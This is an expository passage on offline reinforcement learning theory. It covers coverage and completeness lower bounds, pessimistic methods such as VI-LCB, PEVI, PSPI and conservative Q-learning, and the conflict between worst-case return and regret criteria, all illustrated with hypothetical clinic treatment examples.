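| Share of conditions that the new treatment can produce | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of Z from the other conditions | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Recoveries among all logged conditions | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Outcome Z among all logged conditions | 3/8 | 3/8 |

Counting outcomes does not help, because the totals are the same. The learner could look for conditions that follow the new treatment in one record and appear with their outcome in another, but such matches are rare because there are so many conditions. The functions in F don't help either, because Foster and colleagues set the value of Z so that all conditions have the same value. A single function is then correct no matter which conditions the treatment can produce.

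Foster and colleagues call this *over-coverage*. Concentrability penalizes gaps in a log but not irrelevant data. Che gives the example of a cleaning robot whose data include scenes of the robot on a shelf, which it could never reach by itself. Deleting such records would solve the problem if the learner could identify them.

A log collected entirely by running policies contains no unreachable states. Foster and colleagues prove in a second theorem that, for such logs, the number of records must grow as a power of |S| or exponentially in either the coverage coefficient or the horizon 1/(1 − γ). The log in their construction contains too many states that are reachable but rare.

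### Whole patient histories

Both theorems assume that the log consists of separate records, but hospitals usually keep whole histories, or *trajectories*. In the example above, a history would show the new treatment, the condition that followed and the outcome, so the learner could estimate α by counting.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) showed that histories are not enough if the log covers only one policy and F contains only that policy's value function. Its example lengthens the middle of the process. At each middle step, the behaviour policy takes one of two actions with equal probability. One keeps the patient in the same group of conditions, and the other redraws the condition from all groups. A history links the first treatment to the final outcome only if no redraw occurs. With 30 middle steps, about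 one history in a billion has no redraw, and the rest are as uninformative as separate records. The added steps barely reduce coverage, because at every step half of the records show the action the evaluated policy would take.

Stronger assumptions make efficient learning possible. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk and Weisz, 2024) assumes that the log consists of trajectories and covers all policies, and that every policy's value function is linear in d known features. The number of trajectories needed is then polynomial in d, H and the coverage coefficient C, regardless of the number of states. The method skips states where a one-step target would not be linear and uses the rewards over several steps instead, which is only straightforward when the log records those steps as part of the same trajectory.

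Che estimates that the learner needs roughly C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² histories. If C, H and d are all 10 and the learner may fall short by a tenth of the largest return, it needs 10¹⁵. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient. In 2025, Che suspected that data covering a single policy would be enough if F still contained every policy's value function, but knew of no proof.

Some histories record only how treatment ended. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* shows that one overall score per history is enough for learning total reward, given completeness and coverage of the optimal policy, although the error bound grows by a factor of H. If the goal is to keep a patient's pressure controlled at every visit, and the log records only whether this happened, a learner may need about 2^H histories, or about 17 million for two years of monthly visits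 (H = 24).

### Locating Q* without knowing what to do

None of the lower bounds so far assumes completeness. Chen and Jiang proved that completeness and realizability suffice when the log covers all policies. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) showed that they do not suffice when the log covers only the optimal policy, which had been an open question.

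Their construction can be told as a course of treatment in three stages. A doctor first gives drug u or drug v. One of them controls the patient's pressure in the first month with probability 1/2, and the other with the slightly higher probability 1/2 + Δ. The patient then develops one of 2m conditions, half of which belong to group A and half to group B. The better drug always leads to group B and the worse one to group A. In the second stage there is nothing to decide, and the patient moves on to a state s_A or s_B that reveals the group. In the last stage the doctor chooses among drugs x, y and z:

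| Final state | z | the good one of x and y | the harmful one of x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_A | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| s_B | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The doctors who produced the log gave u and v equally often and always ended with z. The optimal policy gives the better first drug and then z, for a return of 3/2 + Δ. The log covers this policy with C(π*) = 2.

The best final choice is worth 1 in both s_A and s_B, so all 2m conditions have value 1 under Q*. Only two facts about Q* are unknown, which first drug is better and which of x and y is harmful, so F needs only four functions. F is also complete, because updating any of the four candidates for the last stage gives 1 for every condition, and updating that result gives 1 plus the first month's expected reward, which is also in F.

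The learner could identify the better first drug from the rewards in the first month. Telling 1/2 from 1/2 + Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² records. It could also look for a condition that appears in one record after drug u and in another record on the way to s_A or s_B. Among 2m conditions, finding the first such match takes on the order of √m records. The final stage provides no information about x and y, because nobody has used them.

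With too few records, the learner has to guess. If it picks the worse first drug and ends with z, its return is 1/2, which is 1 + Δ below the optimum. Trying x or y in s_A would give 1 or −2 with equal chances, which is worse on average than the 0 from z. Liu and colleagues prove that with n records from each stage, and m at least 4n², the regret averaged over the possible environments is at least

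½(1 + Δ)(1 − 6n²/m − 4√n Δ)

The term 6n²/m limits the contribution from repeated conditions, and 4√n Δ limits the contribution from the first month's rewards. With n = 1,000, m = 10⁸ and Δ = 0.001, the average regret is at least 0.4, which is more than a quarter of the best possible return. To get below a quarter, the learner needs on the order of min(√|S|, 1/Δ²) records.

The theorem also covers a smaller permitted regret ε. Liu and colleagues add an earlier stage after which only a fraction 4ε of patients reach the decision above, while the rest earn nothing. The learner may then still lose no more than 1/4 on those who reach it, but only a fraction 4ε of the records are about them. This gives the full bound:

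n ≥ constant × (1/ε) min(√|S|, 1/Δ²)

The difficulty remains even when the data consist of whole trajectories. The redrawing technique of Jia and colleagues adds a third term, 2^H, to the minimum and removes a factor polynomial in H from the bound.

A learner that confuses two actions whose values differ by Δ usually loses about Δ, but here it loses about 1. The worse first drug has a Q* value of 3/2, which includes the 1 that a doctor would earn in s_A by choosing correctly between x and y. The clinic can't make that choice reliably. The learner can therefore know Q* to within Δ for everything in the log and still not know which policy to deploy.

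The theorem does not rule out safe improvement. Choosing u or v at random and ending with z has a return of 1 + Δ/2, the same as current practice.

### Estimating values and making decisions

Liu and colleagues turn this lesson into a general bound with two parts. Completeness lets the learner discard functions that clearly contradict the log and keep a set that contains Q* with high probability. For any λ > 0, their algorithm returns a policy π̂ with

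J(π*) − E[J(π̂)] ≤ D_λ + λE

The *estimation error* E is the largest squared average Bellman error, under d^π*, of any remaining function. If completeness holds, it shrinks in proportion to C(π*)/n. The *decision complexity* D_λ is the value of a game in which the learner picks a policy, possibly at random, and an opponent picks an environment whose Q* is among the remaining functions. The score is the learner's regret minus λ times the estimation error, both measured in that environment.

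In the three-stage example, nearly all of the difficulty comes from the decision. If all four functions remain, E is only Δ², while D_λ is (1 + Δ)/2 − λΔ² in the game over the construction's environments. The two parts of the bound therefore add up to (1 + Δ)/2 for every λ.

A learner can also act almost optimally when it is far from knowing Q*. Suppose the log leaves two possibilities for a single choice among three drugs. Either x is worth 1 and y is worth 0, or the reverse, and z is worth 0.99 in both cases. The learner can choose z and lose only 0.01. A method that settles on one of the two functions and takes its best action may lose 1.

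### What restores a guarantee

A guarantee requires both the decision part and the estimate part to be small. Liu and colleagues list three ways to control each, and any of the three for one can be combined with any of the three for the other.

A *value gap* assumption makes the decision easier by requiring the best action in every state to beat the second best by at least Δ. The regret is then at most of order (H/Δ)√E, so reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of records needed by 100. The assumption is reasonable in a puzzle where every wrong move is a serious setback. It is hard to believe in medicine, where two drugs may be equally good for some patients. It fails for continuous doses, because a dose just below the best one is almost as good. For doses, Liu and colleagues instead require the value to fall at a minimum rate as the dose moves away from the optimum. This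 holds for a dose-response curve with a single peak but not for one with a flat top.

With *regularisation*, the learner maximises the return minus a penalty, for example α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy, which measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ. The best policy is then unique, and a small error in the values changes it only slightly. A deployer can always add such a penalty, so this is the easiest condition to arrange. However, the guarantee is relative to the best policy under the penalty, which may be much worse than π*. The bound also gets worse as the penalty gets weaker. With ten steps and α = 0.1, the factor in front of √E is about 12 million.

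F must also contain the new optimal value function. If the reference policy in the three-stage example is current practice, x and y carry an infinite penalty, s_A is worth 0 instead of 1, and the conditions in groups A and B no longer have equal values. To represent these values, F must separate the two groups, so the choice of F has to supply the information missing from the log.

*Realizable density ratios* reduce the estimation error without completeness. The learner has a second class of functions, which must contain the ratio d^π*/μ, and uses them as weights to check the average Bellman error under the optimal policy directly. But an analyst who does not know the optimal policy has little basis for choosing this class, and Foster and colleagues warn that it may be prohibitively large without prior knowledge. In the example with the familiar and the new treatment, the right weights would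 mark the conditions that the new treatment can produce, and a class with every possible marking is enormous.

*Linear structure* can be enough even when the log covers only one policy. Che describes a 2024 theorem by Golowich and Moitra that gives a polynomial-time algorithm if the linear functions of the known features are complete and rewards are deterministic and linear. Low-rank processes with known features φ satisfy completeness automatically. The expected value of any function f at the next state is

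Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a)f(s′) = Σ_i φ_i(s,a) [Σ_s′ ψ_i(s′)f(s′)]

and the brackets are constants, so the result is linear in φ. The features have to capture everything that determines the next state, which is much more than predicting rewards well. An engineer who knows the physics of a machine may be able to find such features. A hospital has no comparable theory of its patients.

A guarantee under single-policy coverage is also possible without linearity if F is complete and contains the value function of every policy considered. Liu and colleagues credit this result to Xie, Cheng and others (2021). In the three-stage example, F would have to contain the value function of the policy that always ends with z, which again separates group A from group B.

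The remaining options concern the data. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* assumes only that F contains Q*, but requires of the data that P(s′|s,a) ≤ Cμ(s′) for every possible transition, where μ(s′) is the share of state s′ in the log. This condition, *push-forward coverage*, suits processes in which every action spreads patients randomly over many states. If an action always leads to the same state, P is 1, so that state must make up at least 1/C of the log. In a deterministic process, actions can therefore lead to at most C different states in total.

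Tkachuk and Weisz need whole trajectories, which many organisations already have, and coverage of all policies, which few logs provide. Liu and colleagues propose another kind of data for processes of *low Bellman rank*, in which the average Bellman error of f under π is the inner product of a short vector for π and one for f. The log must come from many policies and contain two independent records from each. The product of the two records' errors then averages to the square of that policy's average error, so the method doesn't need two next states from the same patient. A clinic with many doctors could come close to providing such data if each doctor followed a stable policy and the records named the doctor.

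In the table, "yes" means that the required number of records grows neither with the number of states nor exponentially with the horizon.

| F contains | The log covers | Further assumption | Guarantee of near-optimality | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q^π for all π, linear | all feature directions | none | no | Wang and colleagues |
| Q^π for all π | all policies | none | no | Foster and colleagues |
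| Q^π for all π, linear | all policies | whole trajectories | yes | Tkachuk and Weisz |
| Q^π for one π | that policy | whole trajectories | no | Jia and colleagues |
| Q* | every transition (push-forward) | none | yes | *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* |
| Q* | all policies | completeness | yes | Chen and Jiang |
| Q* | optimal policy | completeness | no | Liu and colleagues |
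| Q* | optimal policy | completeness or density ratios, plus a value gap | yes | Liu and colleagues |
| Q* with penalty | optimal policy with penalty | completeness or density ratios | yes, for the penalised goal | Liu and colleagues |
| Q*, linear | optimal policy | linear completeness, linear rewards | yes | Golowich and Moitra |
| Q^π for all π | optimal policy | completeness | yes | Xie, Cheng and others |

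## Choosing by the lower bound: how pessimism weakens the coverage requirement

A learner that picks the policy with the highest estimate needs a log that covers every policy it might pick. Most of this requirement goes away under *pessimism*, where the learner attaches an interval to each estimate and picks the policy with the highest lower bound.

### One decision

Suppose the clinic chooses once among several drugs. Drug a has a true average outcome r(a), and the log gives an estimate r̂(a) with an interval that extends w(a) to either side. Assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true average. Let â be the drug with the highest lower end, r̂(a) − w(a). Then for any drug a,

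r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − w(â)

r̂(â) − w(â) ≥ r̂(a) − w(a)

r̂(a) − w(a) ≥ r(a) − 2w(a)

The first line holds because the interval for â contains r(â), the second because â has the highest lower end, and the third because the interval for a contains r(a). If a is the best drug, the clinic loses at most 2w(a), the full width of that drug's interval, however wide the other intervals are. If the clinic had instead picked the drug with the highest estimate, the same reasoning would only limit the loss to w(a) + w(â), and w(â) may be huge.

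*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two drugs. One has a true average of 1 and nearly all of the records, say 999. The other has a true average of 0 and a single record. If individual outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the worse drug has the higher observed average in about 16% of logs, and a million more records on the better drug would hardly change that. With δ = 0.05, the confidence intervals have half-widths of 0.10 for the better drug and 3.19 for the worse one. Under the lower-bound rule, the worse drug is chosen only if its single record exceeds about 4.1, which happens in about two logs in 100,000.

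These half-widths come from the formula w(a) = √(2 log(4A/δ)/N_a), where A is the number of drugs and N_a the number of records for drug a. For one decision, C(π*) is 1 divided by the best drug's share of the log. Rashidinejad and colleagues first proved the resulting guarantee, which in Chen and colleagues' version limits the loss to

4√(C(π*) log(4A/δ)/N)

once the total number of records N is at least 8C(π*) log(2/δ). With ten drugs, of which the best went to 10% of patients, about 107,000 records bring the loss down to a tenth of a standard deviation. It makes no difference how the other 90% of the records divide among the other nine drugs. The clinic also doesn't need to know C(π*), because it computes the intervals from the counts alone.

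### What "optimal" means now

The three lines hold for every drug a, so the clinic can compare its choice with whichever drug gives the strongest guarantee. Suppose the best drug averages 80 points but has a half-width of 30, while another averages 75 with a half-width of 2. The first comparison guarantees the clinic only 20 points, but the second guarantees 71. The same argument works for policies. If w(π) is the half-width of the interval for J(π), then

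J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2w(π) for every policy π

A pessimistic method is therefore guaranteed to learn a policy nearly as good as the best one the log covers. If the log doesn't cover the optimal policy, the best covered policy is worse than the optimal one. In the clinic whose doctors raise the dose for half of the uncontrolled patients and never switch drugs, the best covered policy always raises the dose and has a return of 7.03. The optimal policy switches drugs and has a return of 7.40. More records bring the learned policy's return closer to 7.03, but they don't close the gap of 0.37 between the best covered policy and the optimal one.

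Current practice is always covered, since C(π_b) = 1 when the log follows π_b. The new policy can still be worse than current practice by up to 2w(π_b), but a variant that uses the worst-case difference between the two policies removes this slack.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, explain why it pays to err on the low side. For any estimate Ĵ, the policy π̂ that maximises it satisfies

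J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ min_π {[J(π*) − J(π)] + [J(π) − Ĵ(π)]} + max_π [Ĵ(π) − J(π)]

The minimum is small if there is a good policy that Ĵ does not badly underestimate, but a small maximum requires that Ĵ not badly overestimate any policy. Buckman and colleagues expect this second condition to fail in most real problems, because bad policies far outnumber good ones and a log contains little information about most of them, so Ĵ will rate some bad policy as excellent.

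They also consider subtracting only a fraction α of the uncertainty. If u(π) limits the error for policy π, the bound becomes

min_π {[J(π*) − J(π)] + (1 + α)u(π)} + (1 − α) max_π u(π)

With u = 1 for the optimal policy and u = 20 for the least certain one, the bound is 21 at α = 0, 11.5 at α = 0.5 and 2 at α = 1. The bound is always smallest at α = 1, but Buckman and colleagues expect the best setting to lie between 0 and 1, which is plausible because most problems are not the worst case.

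### Subtracting the uncertainty at every step

With several steps, the obvious interval for J(π) has a width that depends on C(π), which the clinic cannot calculate. *VI-LCB*, short for value iteration with lower confidence bounds, avoids the problem by subtracting a penalty for each state-action pair. It estimates the transition probabilities P̂ from the counts in the log, starts with Q̂ = 0 everywhere and repeats the update

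Q̂(s,a) ← max{r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q̂(s′,a′) − b(s,a), 0}

The penalty b(s,a) is smaller when the pair (s,a) has more records. For a pair with no records, the penalty is at least as large as the largest possible return, so its estimated value is 0. After enough rounds, the method takes the action with the highest Q̂ in each state.

Suppose the original clinic has 10,000 records of raising the dose for uncontrolled patients and ten of switching. Half the patients came under control after raising, and eight of the ten did after switching. For simplicity, suppose also that the values of the controlled and uncontrolled states under current practice are known to be 8.59 and 7.03. The best estimate for switching once is 7.45, against 7.03 for raising the dose. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives 95% intervals for the two recovery rates of plus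 or minus 47 percentage points for switching and 1.5 for raising. The lower ends of the values are then 6.79 for switching and 7.01 for raising, so the doctors continue to raise the dose. If 80 of 100 patients had come under control after switching, its lower end would be 7.24 and the recommendation would change.

The argument for one decision carries over. Let V^π(s) be the expected return from state s under π, and V̂(s) the highest Q̂(s,a) in that state. Assume that b is at least as large as the error in each estimated update. Every update then starts from values that are too low and subtracts enough to cover any overestimate, so V̂ never exceeds the true value of the policy that the method returns. For any comparison policy π that takes a single action in each state, π(s) is among the actions that the method considers. Ignoring the small error from stopping after finitely many rounds,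 this gives

V̂(s) ≥ r(s,π(s)) + γE[V̂(s′)] − 2b(s,π(s))

The method subtracts one b itself, and the other allows for an underestimate in P̂. The true V^π satisfies the same relation as an equality without the last term. Subtracting one from the other leaves

V^π(s) − V̂(s) ≤ γE[V^π(s′) − V̂(s′)] + 2b(s,π(s))

Applying this inequality to s′, then to the state after it, and so on, adds up the penalties along the path of π:

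J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) E_{d^π}[b(s,a)]

This is again twice the half-width, now summed over the places that π would visit. It does not include the occupancy of the learned policy π̂, which was the reason the earlier methods had to assume all-policy coverage.

### How many records a small problem needs

When the learner can keep a separate value for every state and action, theorists know almost exactly how much data single-policy coverage requires. Chen and colleagues prove that VI-LCB comes within ε of the optimal return with a number of records of order

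S · C(π*)/((1 − γ)³ε²)

where S is the number of states, and that no method can do better in the worst case. Both statements leave out constants, and the first also leaves out logarithmic factors. Theorists therefore call VI-LCB *minimax optimal*, a term that refers to the number of records and not to the policy.

Each factor in the formula comes from the lower-bound construction. A patient in one of S − 1 states earns 1 per step until leaving, which happens with probability about 1 − γ at each step. One of two treatments lowers this probability by an amount of order (1 − γ)²ε, and the better treatment differs from state to state. Telling the two probabilities apart takes about (1 − γ)/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) records, or 1/((1 − γ)³ε²). Each of these states makes up only about 1/(S · C(π*)) of the log, so the whole log must be S · C(π*) times as large.

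Rashidinejad and colleagues had proved a similar upper bound in 2021, with (1 − γ)⁵ in place of (1 − γ)³. The difference is a factor of 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues credit Li and others (2024) with closing this gap, which took two changes. First, the earlier analysis used fresh records in every round of updates, while the later one reuses the whole log and accounts for the resulting dependence between rounds. Second, the penalty now scales mainly with how much the values of the possible next states vary, rather than with the largest possible return. In the clinic, the largest return is 10, while the values of the two states differ by 1.56.

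The formula grows with S, while the number of transition probabilities grows with S² times the number of actions. A learner can therefore find a good policy from a log that is too small to estimate the whole process. If the log covers the optimal policy well, the learner needs fewer records than it would with a simulator that samples every state-action pair equally often, by a factor roughly equal to the number of actions. However, the formula is of little use for planning a study because the constant in the proof exceeds 19,000.

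Records of good decisions are especially valuable. For a single decision in each of at least two states, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the pessimistic rule loses about

√(S(C(π*) − 1)/N) + S/N

and that no method can improve on this rate. With ten states and 10,000 records, the loss is about 0.03 if C(π*) is 2, but only 0.001 if an optimal policy produced the log. The rule adapts to the quality of the log without knowing it. They conjectured that VI-LCB also adapts in this way over many steps.

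With only one state, picking the most common drug can do far better than the pessimistic guarantee. If the best drug went to 60% of 1,000 patients, this simple rule fails in fewer than two logs in a billion. It works only because the doctors mostly chose the best drug. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the pessimistic rule cannot match the best possible rate both when the doctors mostly chose the best drug and when they did not, without information about which case applies.

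### From tables to features

Counts are useless when almost every patient is in a new state. *PEVI*, or pessimistic value iteration, which Jin and others proposed in 2020, replaces them with regression. In each round it fits a linear function of known features φ(s,a) to the usual targets and subtracts

b(s,a) = (β/√n) √(φ(s,a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(s,a))

where n is the number of records, Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the log, up to a small correction that keeps it invertible, and β depends on the number of features and the horizon. In the earlier example with logged doses of 10 mg and 30 mg, the penalty for 60 mg is about four times the penalty for 20 mg.

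Jiang and Xie show that PEVI's guarantee has the same form as VI-LCB's, with the penalties summed along the path of the comparison policy. But PEVI's guarantee requires more than Bellman completeness, because the penalty contains a square root. Subtracting it from a fitted linear function gives a nonlinear function outside F, which the next round then starts from. The usual remedy is to assume that the Bellman update maps every function, including those outside F, into F. Jiang and Xie note that, for linear functions, this amounts to assuming a low-rank process with known features.

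PEVI also needs data that cover every feature direction the comparison policy uses, not just the average. A policy that gives half of the patients no drug and the other half 40 mg has an average dose of 20 mg, so its coefficient for average features is 1. But the penalties that PEVI applies at 0 and 40 mg correspond to a coefficient of 5, and so to five times as many records.

### The worst value function that fits the log

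A method that Xie, Cheng and others published in 2021 applies pessimism to the whole return at once. For each policy π, it keeps the functions in F whose estimated squared Bellman error on the log is below a threshold, a set called the *version space*. The lower bound for π is the lowest return that any function in this set predicts for it, and the method picks the policy with the highest lower bound.

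In the original clinic, where nobody has switched drugs, switching once and then resuming current practice could be worth anything from 6.33 to 7.73. If F contains functions across this range, all of them are consistent with the log and stay in the version space, so the lower bound is 6.33. The lower bound for raising the dose is close to 7.03. The method accounts for poor coverage without calculating C(π), because the functions left in the version space give different values for a poorly covered policy.

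The threshold is loose enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true Q^π stays in the version space of every policy π. The lower bound is then valid. It is also close to J(π) if the log covers π, because every remaining function has a small Bellman error under μ and therefore a small one under d^π. Jiang and Xie give the result, for a set Π of candidate policies:

J(π) − J(π̂) ≲ (V_max/(1 − γ)) √(C(π) log(|F||Π|/δ)/n)

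The comparison policy π can be any member of Π, provided that F is complete for π. For the other candidates, F only has to contain their value functions, because their lower bounds must be valid but need not be tight. The coefficient for average features can replace C(π), so the guarantee requires no more records for the policy that splits patients between 0 and 40 mg than for one that gives everyone 20 mg. A related method uses transition models instead of value functions. It keeps every model that fits the log almost as well as the best one, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models.

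Searching all policies is rarely feasible. With four treatments, there are about a million policies that take one action per state if there are ten states, and about 10⁶⁰ if there are a hundred. So Xie, Cheng and others also proposed an iterative version, *PSPI*. It starts with a policy that picks treatments uniformly at random, then repeats two steps. First it finds the most pessimistic function f that fits the log for the current policy. Then it multiplies the probability of each treatment by exp(ηf(s,a)), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

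After K rounds, PSPI returns the K policies it has produced, and each new patient is treated throughout with one drawn at random. Stopping after K rounds adds an error proportional to 1/√K. PSPI needs completeness for every policy it might produce, a stronger assumption than the full search makes. For linear functions, the first step is a convex problem that standard software can solve.

### What deep-learning methods give up

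Neural networks break these proofs in several places. Adaptations of PEVI often use the network's last layer as the features φ and compute the penalty from them. But the network learned those features from the same log, and the resulting intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true values. For PSPI, finding the most pessimistic function means solving a minimisation with a maximisation inside it, which is hard to tune for neural networks, so practical versions go back to repeated fitting. Jiang and Xie point out that repeated fitting fixes the values of later steps before it reaches earlier ones, which makes it hard for pessimism about the whole return to influence those later values.

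Using a separate network for the policy causes another difficulty. The proofs rely on choosing the best action in each state independently, but a network that improves its choices in one state may worsen them in another. Training weights these gains and losses by μ, whereas the guarantee needs them weighted by the comparison policy's occupancy. Coverage cannot correct for this difference, because gains and losses that cancel under μ may not cancel under that occupancy. Jiang and Xie describe finding an efficient method for this case as an open problem.

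*Conservative Q-learning*, which Kumar and others introduced in 2020, does without explicit intervals. A common form adds a term to the squared Bellman error:

α E_μ[log Σ_a′ exp Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Minimising this term lowers high values in general and raises the values of the actions in the log. For a table of values with fixed targets y(s,a) and half the squared error as the other term, setting the derivative to zero gives

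Q(s,a) = y(s,a) − α(σ(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1)

where σ(a|s) is proportional to exp Q(s,a). With α = 1, an action that has a probability of 20% under σ but only 1% in the log loses 19 points. An action with 50% under σ and 80% in the log gains 0.4, so Q is not a lower bound for every pair. It is only too low on average under σ. The correction also depends on an action's share of the log and not on the number of records. A log with a hundred times as many patients produces the same correction, although the intervals would be ten times narrower.

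Liu and colleagues were the first to analyse conservative Q-learning beyond small state spaces. Their lower bound for Q* with partial coverage applies to every algorithm, so conservative Q-learning also needs an extra condition, such as a value gap or regularisation.

Many other deep methods use *behaviour regularisation*, which penalises a policy for departing from π_b. Buckman and colleagues show that this is a special case of pessimism with a crude measure of uncertainty. In their version, the penalty is proportional to the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. Like the correction in conservative Q-learning, this penalty does not shrink as the log grows. If doctors raise the dose for half of the uncontrolled patients, the policy of raising it for all of them is at a distance of 1/2 from current practice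 in that state, however many records the clinic collects. At γ = 0.9 and full strength, the penalty is 50 per visit, while the largest possible return is 10. The method therefore copies current practice even when there are enough records to prove that always raising the dose is better.

Copying also works badly when the log mixes a few expert decisions with many random ones. A method that stays close to the average decision gets worse as random records accumulate, but Buckman and colleagues expect a method that subtracts real uncertainty from its value estimates to keep performing about as well as the experts.

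The most common penalty uses the logarithm of π(a|s)/π_b(a|s), whose average under π is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In a single decision, the best policy under this penalty chooses actions with probabilities proportional to π_b(a|s) exp(Q̂(s,a)/α). If doctors choose an action for one patient in 1,000, an overestimate of 6.9α is enough to make the policy choose it as often as an equally good action that doctors almost always choose. For one patient in a million, the overestimate needed only doubles, to 13.8α, but the typical error in the estimate grows by a factor of about 32, so the penalty gives the least protection for actions with the least data.

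Over many steps, a small logarithmic penalty can correspond to an even larger departure from the data. Suppose a policy always takes the action that doctors choose 91% of the time. Over 50 visits the penalties add up to only 4.7α, yet the policy's sequence of actions is 112 times as likely under the policy as under the doctors. Over 100 visits the total penalty doubles to 9.4α and the ratio rises to about 12,500. Jiang and Xie add that, in recent work on training language models with human feedback, such a penalty alone did not keep policies within the data.

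## Where safety and optimality choose differently

Choosing by the lower bound serves both optimality and safety, but the two aims can still require different treatments, even for a single decision.

### One log, two answers

Suppose the clinic has given its current treatment in 10,000 cases and 60% of them succeeded. It has tried a rival in 20 cases, of which 15, or 75%, succeeded. It must now choose one treatment for all future patients. Hoeffding's inequality, in the form that Jiang and Xie use, puts the true success rate within

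√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

of the observed rate with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of cases. At δ = 0.05 this distance is 0.014 for the current treatment and 0.304 for the rival. The separate 95% intervals are [0.586, 0.614] and, because no rate exceeds 1, [0.446, 1].

A clinic that wants the best *worst-case return* compares the lower ends and keeps the current treatment, since 0.586 is more than 0.446.

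*Worst-case regret* is the furthest the clinic's success rate could fall below that of the better treatment. If the clinic keeps the current treatment, that treatment could succeed in 58.6% of cases when the rival would have succeeded in all of them, a regret of 0.41. If it switches, the rival could succeed in 44.6% of cases when the current treatment would have succeeded in 61.4%, a regret of 0.17. A clinic that wants the smallest worst-case regret therefore picks the rival.

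A clinic that accepts *no loss against the current treatment* keeps what it has, because the rival could be worse by 0.17.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative interval, but a tighter one changes none of these choices. The exact binomial interval for the rival is about [0.51, 0.91], which gives regrets of 0.10 for switching to it and 0.32 for staying.

More trials of the rival would end the disagreement. If its success rate stayed at 75%, the choices would be:

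| Criterion | 15 of 20 | 60 of 80 | 75 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst-case return | current | rival | rival |
| Smallest worst-case regret | rival | rival | rival |
| No loss against the current treatment | current | current | rival |

The middle column shows the difference between a higher guaranteed success rate and a guaranteed improvement. After 80 trials, the rival's lower end is 0.598, which is above the current treatment's lower end but below its upper end of 0.614. The clinic can guarantee a higher minimum success rate with the rival, but it cannot rule out that the rival is 1.5 points worse than the current treatment.

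With only two treatments, minimising worst-case regret means choosing the treatment whose interval has the higher midpoint. Unless an interval reaches 0 or 1, this is the treatment with the higher estimate, however few cases that estimate is based on. If the clinic may divide its patients at random, giving the rival treatment to 71% of them lowers the worst-case average regret to 0.12 per patient.

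With more than two options, adding one that the regret criterion would never select can change which one it does select. Suppose the clinic also considers a third drug that nobody has tried, so its interval is [0, 1]. The rival's worst-case regret rises to 0.55, because the new drug might always succeed. The regret of keeping the current treatment is still 0.41, so the clinic should now keep it. Once two options might be perfect, every option's worst-case regret is measured against the same upper end of 1, and the criterion selects the same treatment as worst-case return. Because there are many untried drugs, the clinic's choice depends on which ones it considers.

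### Three rules with the same worst case

Most theorems about pessimistic methods bound the regret, which raises the question of whether pessimism is the best way to keep regret small. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied this for a single choice among k options. They compared rules that choose the option with the highest value of

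r̂(a) + α/√N(a)

where r̂(a) is the observed average and N(a) the number of records. Let β/√N(a) be the half-width of a confidence interval. Setting α = −β gives the pessimistic rule, α = 0 goes by the estimate alone, and α = β gives an *optimistic* rule, which chooses the highest upper end.

The earlier argument for one decision extends to every α. Let a* be the best option and â the chosen one. Because â has the highest score, its estimate trails that of a* by at most α/√N(â) − α/√N(a*). Adding the two half-widths gives

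r(a*) − r(â) ≤ (β − α)/√N(a*) + (β + α)/√N(â)

At α = −β, this is the usual pessimistic bound. Under the optimistic rule, the only record count that matters is the chosen option's. For these two rules and every α in between, the right-hand side is at most 2β/√N_min, where N_min is the smallest number of records for any option.

Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a regret below the order of 1/√N_min for all problems with the given numbers of records. Optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules are therefore all minimax optimal, up to a logarithmic factor.

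This does not contradict the earlier theorems, in which pessimism needed far less data than plain maximisation. Those theorems take the worst case over problems where the log covers the best option to a stated degree. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of records for each option and let any option be the best, including the one with the fewest records, in which case no method of using the log helps much.

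The rules still behave very differently on any particular problem. Suppose we use the 95% intervals from the example, and the current treatment's estimated and true success rates are both 60%. The table shows how many successes in 20 trials the rival needs under each rule, and how much the clinic loses on average if the rival's true rate is 75% or 45%.

| Rule | Successes the rival needs | Average loss if the rival's rate is 75% | Average loss if it is 45% |
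|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 18 | 0.136 | below 0.001 |
| Estimate alone | 13 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Optimistic | 7 | below 0.001 | 0.131 |

### When optimism wins

To choose well, the pessimistic rule needs many records of only one good option, but the optimistic rule needs many records of every option that is clearly worse than some good one, because the upper bound on a bad option's value stays high when there are few records of it. Roughly speaking, choosing by the estimate alone requires both.

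Xiao and colleagues turn this into a count. Suppose m of the k options, chosen at random, have unlimited records, and the others have one record each. Comparing their upper bounds on regret, they show that pessimism has the lower bound with probability at least

1 − m!(k − m)!/k!

The only unfavourable case is when the m worst options have all the records. The probability of avoiding it is 1/2 for two options, one of them well documented, and 99.6% for ten options, five of them well documented.

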